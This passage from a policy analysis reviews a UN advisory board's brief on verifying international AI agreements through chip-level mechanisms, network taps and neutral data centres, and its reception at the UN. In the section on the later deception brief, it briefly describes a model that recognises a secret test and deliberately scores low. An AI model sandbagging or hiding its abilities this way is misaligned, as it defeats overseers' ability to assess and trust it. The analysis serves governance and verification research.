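The device splits the optical signal so that the operator can see everything the inspector receives, and neither side has to trust the other's processors. It is still a design, but Cankaya and colleagues think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months. It would catch people sending out the results of secret work, but not the work itself, and someone would have to watch the building for hidden connections.

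### Chips with verification built in

The most ambitious option is a new generation of chips with a verification mechanism in the path that code and data take. The board says such a chip could attest to any property of a computation or enforce it, perhaps even if a state had physical possession of the chip. In principle, it could certify that a training run stayed below 10^26 FLOP, or stop the run at that limit, without revealing anything about the model.

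One family of designs is the *flexible hardware-enabled guarantee*, or FlexHEG. Scher and Thiergart describe a secure processor that sits beside the AI chip, takes snapshots of its memory and compares them with the declared work. It can also control which other chips the AI chip communicates with, and its enclosure might destroy the chip if anyone tampers with it. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then add it to existing chips, so this option overlaps with retrofitting. Ammann and Dalrymple, the brief's two reviewers, co-wrote a report on FlexHEGs in April 2025, two months before the brief came out.

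Harack and colleagues are more sceptical about adding new mechanisms to AI chips. NVIDIA, Huawei and other chip companies might have to cooperate, and they guard their designs closely. Checking the entire structure of a finished cutting-edge chip destroys it, so a buyer could take apart a sample but would still have to trust the chips put into service. The new chips would also take several years to make up a meaningful share of the world's computing power. As of April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classed on-chip meters, proofs of training and hardware off-switches as still needing research and development.

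A chip that can block computations also gives power to whoever controls the blocking. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

### Neutral data centres

Finally, rivals could jointly build and guard a data centre. Each could send in encrypted secrets, knowing that the other had inspected the same machines and that only an agreed result would leave the building.

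The board lists this as a separate option, but Harack and colleagues treat it as part of a larger system. Each state would do its everyday computing in its own data centres, where confidential computing or network devices would fingerprint the work. The neutral centre would receive selected records, confirm that they matched the fingerprints and test whether the work had followed the rules. It would need far less capacity than the data centres it checked. States worried about current military secrets could negotiate a delay before their records went to the centre.

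The neutral centre would still need chips, and a state that distrusts their manufacturer would still distrust them there. The centre would also hold both sides' most valuable secrets, making it an obvious target for spies. The host country might be tempted to seize it if the agreement collapsed. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order", and Harack and colleagues say that research is still needed to develop a realistic plan for building such a centre.

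### How long it might take

The board found no consensus on whether hardware could verify agreements between states. The most optimistic experts thought that production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, which is little compared with the billions that large AI projects cost. The most pessimistic thought it was impossible. The board does not name these experts or say which designs they had in mind, so they may have been judging different hardware. That could explain part of the gap, because Harack and colleagues estimate that new features inside AI chips would take several years, while separate devices might take only several months of concentrated work, partly because older factories could make them.

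Three longer studies offer more detail, though they share some authors, several of whom attended the board's roundtable. The earliest, by Scher and Thiergart, came out seven months before the brief.

Harack and colleagues deliberately made pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers could spread training over many small sites with little loss of efficiency, that algorithms would improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies would rely on AI, and that treaties might cover even those uses. They concluded that states could not yet verify rules on the computing done in data centres, but could after five years of serious effort, possibly sooner. They were much less hopeful about detailed rules for AI-enabled weapons.

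Baker and colleagues drew on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and considered only projects that use thousands of high-end chips for months. They describe six layers of verification: features inside chips, network taps, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and intelligence agencies. Each layer has to confirm that declared work is described accurately and follows the rules, that known data centres are not doing anything else, and that there are no hidden ones. The weakest of these checks limits the whole layer, because a cheat will target it. Combining layers makes violations harder to hide. If three independent layers each have a 50% chance of catching a violation, it has a one in eight chance of escaping all three. But the group expected that states could probably get around the technical layers until much more research and testing had been done.

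Scher and Thiergart reached a similar view from published research and conversations with experts. Most of the methods they examined needed years of development, but they argued that access can often make up for missing technology. If governments let them in, inspectors could immediately visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras.

All this supports the board's advice to begin with self-reporting and audit trails. Declarations would still be useful once better hardware arrived, because Kimpson's monitor and the system that Baker and colleagues propose both check what an operator has declared. Until then, a government would have to rely mainly on inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence to catch a rival that lied.

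### Work under way in late 2026

Engineers have begun to combine verification methods. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware firm Amodo, describes the firm's pilot system, which uses network taps on a rack of H200 chips and reruns computations to check them. The pilot covers more than one chip, but according to Baker and colleagues, developers were already approaching hundreds of thousands of chips for frontier training in early 2025.

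The start-up Lucid Computing is testing verification devices on racks of H100 servers by having government-funded attackers try to defeat them. The attackers control the test plan and publish their results even when a device fails. The board's experts lacked this kind of evidence when they disagreed so widely. But it may not be enough for the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) said in November that finding arrangements acceptable to both would take further research, testing and discussions with public authorities and industry.

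## How the brief was received and what followed at the UN

The brief does not seem to have led to discussions of that kind. Government responses, newspaper reports and published criticism are hard to find, though a few organisations described the brief to their own readers.

The fullest summary of the brief is *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, by CADE, a project that helps civil-society groups take part in digital policy. It is mostly accurate and doesn't criticize the brief, but it makes progress sound easier than the board did. CADE says verification could begin with compute tracking and move on to hardware, whereas the board would begin with self-reporting or audit trails. CADE also says only that hardware verification needs "substantial investment and coordination", leaving out the experts who thought it was impossible between states.

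The ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications, made more official use of the brief in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). It cites the board on what outsiders might verify, including how people use a model and how much compute it needs. But the ITU is more confident than the board, which thought verification "could be" one of the most important ways to reduce the risks. The ITU writes that verification "will be essential" for turning voluntary principles into coordinated action, as it has been for arms control and climate agreements. In those cases governments had agreed on something to verify, but they have no comparable agreement to limit frontier AI.

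The Global Young Academy, which belongs to the board's network, reported that participants in the roundtable generally agreed that efforts to improve trust in AI should also consider global inclusion. The board barely addressed this concern in the brief. It wrote that verification could help spread AI's benefits more fairly, but did not explain how.

Eight days after publication, Jonas Kgomo announced the brief on a mailing list about guaranteed-safe AI. The online archive shows 18 views of the message, though subscribers may have read it by email.

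### Use inside the UN

The United Nations reports that in 2025 it sent nine briefs to its Resident Coordinators, who lead its work in individual countries. The board published nine briefs that year, so the verification brief was presumably among them. Most Resident Coordinators probably had little immediate use for it, since few countries have a frontier AI developer.

Secretary-General Guterres received a dedicated briefing from the board's programme that year, but it covered neurotechnology and synthetic biology. The programme also presented its survey of emerging science to his senior managers in April, two months before the verification brief came out.

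All this comes from the programme's own account, which mostly counts activities. The programme finished nine briefs against a target of six. It states that UN leaders and Resident Coordinators used the board's work to inform their decisions, but gives no example of a decision that changed. It had no outside evaluation that year. The account is not always clear even about activities. Its summary mentions published translations of only two briefs, while its results table lists all of them as translated into every official UN language.

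The UN Scientific Advisory Board had suggested it might examine other approaches to AI verification in future briefs. In March 2026, its list of publications still had only one brief on the subject. The board's next brief on AI was about deception.

### From checking developers to testing models

The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *AI Deception*, published on 19 March 2026, deals with AI systems that mislead people or other systems about what they know, intend or can do. The board distinguishes this from ordinary mistakes. It warns that this deception has already appeared in widely used systems, and that tools for detecting and controlling it are not keeping pace. In the first episode of the board's podcast, UN Interviews' *What happens when AI learns to lie?* (2026), Bengio discussed deception with the AI policy expert Charlotte Stix.

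The earlier brief listed capability test results among the claims that outsiders might verify, but deception by a model can make those results misleading. Confidential computing can prove that a certain model scored 14 per cent on a secret test. If the model recognised the test and deliberately did badly, the score is genuine but misleading, and even the developer may not know. A record of the compute used in training avoids this problem because it does not depend on how the model behaves, but it reveals much less about what the model can do.

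The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) raised the same problem in its preliminary report on 1 July. The panel defines verification as "the process of assessing whether AI systems function as intended" and considers it an open challenge. The board's definition instead concerns whether one party can confirm what another has done. A developer could satisfy the board's definition by accounting for every chip and training run, but still be unable to show that its model works as intended.

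The panel shares the board's worry about unchecked claims. Leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed certain levels of risk, but they set those levels themselves and nobody outside verifies them. Government experts mostly see the test data that developers choose to share. The panel would like independent assessment of the kind used for medicines and aircraft. It also suggests that trusted evaluators might need deeper access to closed models, for instance to run software that reads a model's internal activity and predicts whether the model is being honest. It does not discuss reporting training runs through compute providers or building verification into chips.

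The panel's 386 references do not include the verification brief, though they do include the board's brief on deception, which the panel cites for the point that international coordination could reduce global risks. The panel almost certainly knew about the earlier verification brief, because Bengio sits on both bodies, panel member Rita Orji attended the brief's roundtable, and three people from United Nations University, which drafts the board's briefs, helped draft and edit the panel's report. It more likely left the brief out for lack of time, since it had only about three months between its first meeting and its deadline.

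The panel's mandate may matter more in the long run. The General Assembly restricted the panel to non-military matters, but the board's main argument for verification is the danger of an arms race between major powers. The panel warns of a "race to the bottom" on safety, but it cannot properly assess whether verification would reassure rival armed forces. It must also avoid prescribing policy, so it would have difficulty endorsing a licensing system for developers.

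The panel and the board also see the concentration of the chip industry differently. The board considers it an advantage because fewer companies have to agree to a verification system. The panel notes that at several steps in the supply chain, a single company has at least 80 per cent of the world market, and worries about high prices, political power and countries' dependence on foreign suppliers. It wants to reduce "the coercive power of withdrawing compute support". The board's reporting scheme would rely on that power, since providers would refuse to serve unregistered developers. A government that already fears losing access to foreign chips may see the scheme as another threat to that access.

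At the launch, Guterres introduced the panel as the first global and fully independent scientific body of its kind (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). It now has the UN's only standing mandate for regular scientific assessment of AI. Its next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027 (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *Preliminary Report* page). The panel also plans shorter briefs on subjects including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance. Military competition will have to remain with the board or go to another body.

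### Geneva and Bridgetown

Governments discussed the panel's findings in Geneva in July 2026, at the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Finlay and Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, who were among the leaders of the Dialogue's work on safety, later set out what they wanted from the UN in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026). They want developers to publish their safety protocols and to release new systems only after independent tests against agreed capability thresholds. They also want clear monitoring and reporting of incidents after release.

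This check would come much later than the board's. Under the reporting scheme, a developer would give notice before training began, when nobody yet knew what the model could do. Finlay and Bogantes Zamora would test the model directly once it existed. Testing is a better guide to the model's abilities, at least if the model does not hide them, but it comes too late if training the model is itself dangerous, or if a rival government uses the model without ever releasing it.

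The two also complain that scientists who study AI's risks and diplomats who negotiate about them have no structured way to talk to each other. They propose a formal channel from the AI panel into the Dialogue before the meeting in May. They would build common safety standards on existing texts, such as the OECD's AI principles and the commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024. They do not mention the verification brief.

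At a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, Guterres called on governments to begin discussing a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a reprint of the UN's news report, the framework would include common approaches to testing, basic transparency requirements, and "independent evaluation and oversight of advanced AI models". Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted governments to develop it within a year and asked for more openness about serious incidents and near misses.

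Neither account mentions the brief or any of its technical methods. Independent oversight could use all of those methods, or it could mean a committee that just reads what companies send it. Much would depend on whether the overseers could inspect data centres or obtain a provider's records, which Guterres's list does not specify.

Participants at Bridgetown proposed regional pools of AI chips that would give every country basic access to computing power. Inclusion, a concern raised at the board's roundtable, has therefore since been more visible at the UN than the idea of monitoring chips, although nothing suggests that the roundtable was the reason.

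Some leaders also wanted a way to make developers comply. President Emmanuel Macron of France argued that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security before they could sell in a market. Eighteen heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, wanted governments to buy a model only if they had the right to cut it off in an emergency. More countries can set conditions of sale than can withhold chips, though a large developer could do without a market as small as Barbados. Such conditions would also have no effect on a model that a government built for its own army.

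Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so he will not see the framework through. His departure also makes the board's future less certain. The programme that supports it runs until the end of 2027, but the board exists to advise the Secretary-General, and Guterres himself disbanded the board he inherited.

### What governments and companies might accept

The United States had already objected to the general idea at a summit in New Delhi in February, where Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that AI could not lead to a brighter future under "bureaucracies and centralised control" (AFP, *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI at global summit*, 2026).

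Harack and colleagues argue that an agreement's political feasibility can depend on whether states can verify it. But Kratsios's objection would stand even if verification worked perfectly. It applies most directly to the version of the board's scheme in which developers notify an international body. It may not rule out a deal with one other government, and the United States issued a joint statement on AI with India the same day. Two governments could use the hardware methods in the brief without involving the UN.

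There is less evidence about China. The board lists it with the EU and the United States as having rules or initiatives under which oversight bodies audit AI safety, but supervising companies at home is very different from letting a rival country check them. Two Chinese experts sit on the AI panel in a personal capacity. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported Guterres's call in Bridgetown without comment.

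Harack's April 2026 argument might appeal more to a government that dislikes global institutions, because much of it is commercial. A developer could win customers by proving that its product obeys the law and protects their data. The same tools could show compliance with company standards, national laws and international agreements, which would save money. Countries that import AI could get proof that a service keeps none of their data. Harack thinks that customers, companies and leading states could start with existing technology.

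Commercial customers could pay for a good deal of verification without a treaty, but they would be less likely to pay for the parts that matter most between rivals. A hospital buying an AI system, for example, wants to know which model it is getting and what happens to patients' records, but it has no reason to pay for a search for secret data centres.

Finlay and Bogantes Zamora noted in September that several chief executives of AI companies were also publicly calling for slower development. If the companies agreed on a limit, such as a minimum pretraining loss for any model, someone would have to check that they kept to it.

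Even if every company obeyed such a limit, those that reached it could probably keep improving their models through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3 was much more capable than GPT-4o, though the two had similar pretraining losses.

Checking the limit would be difficult too. Companies could publish their own figures, but the board considered self-reporting no substitute for external oversight. Confidential computing could let an outsider measure the loss on secret text without seeing the model, but a company close to the limit would be tempted to submit a weaker model than its best. The board's emphasis on compute could help here. If a provider's records showed a training run of 10^27 FLOP, the company would have trouble passing off a much smaller model as the result. Companies with their own data centres would have to open their records to someone else.
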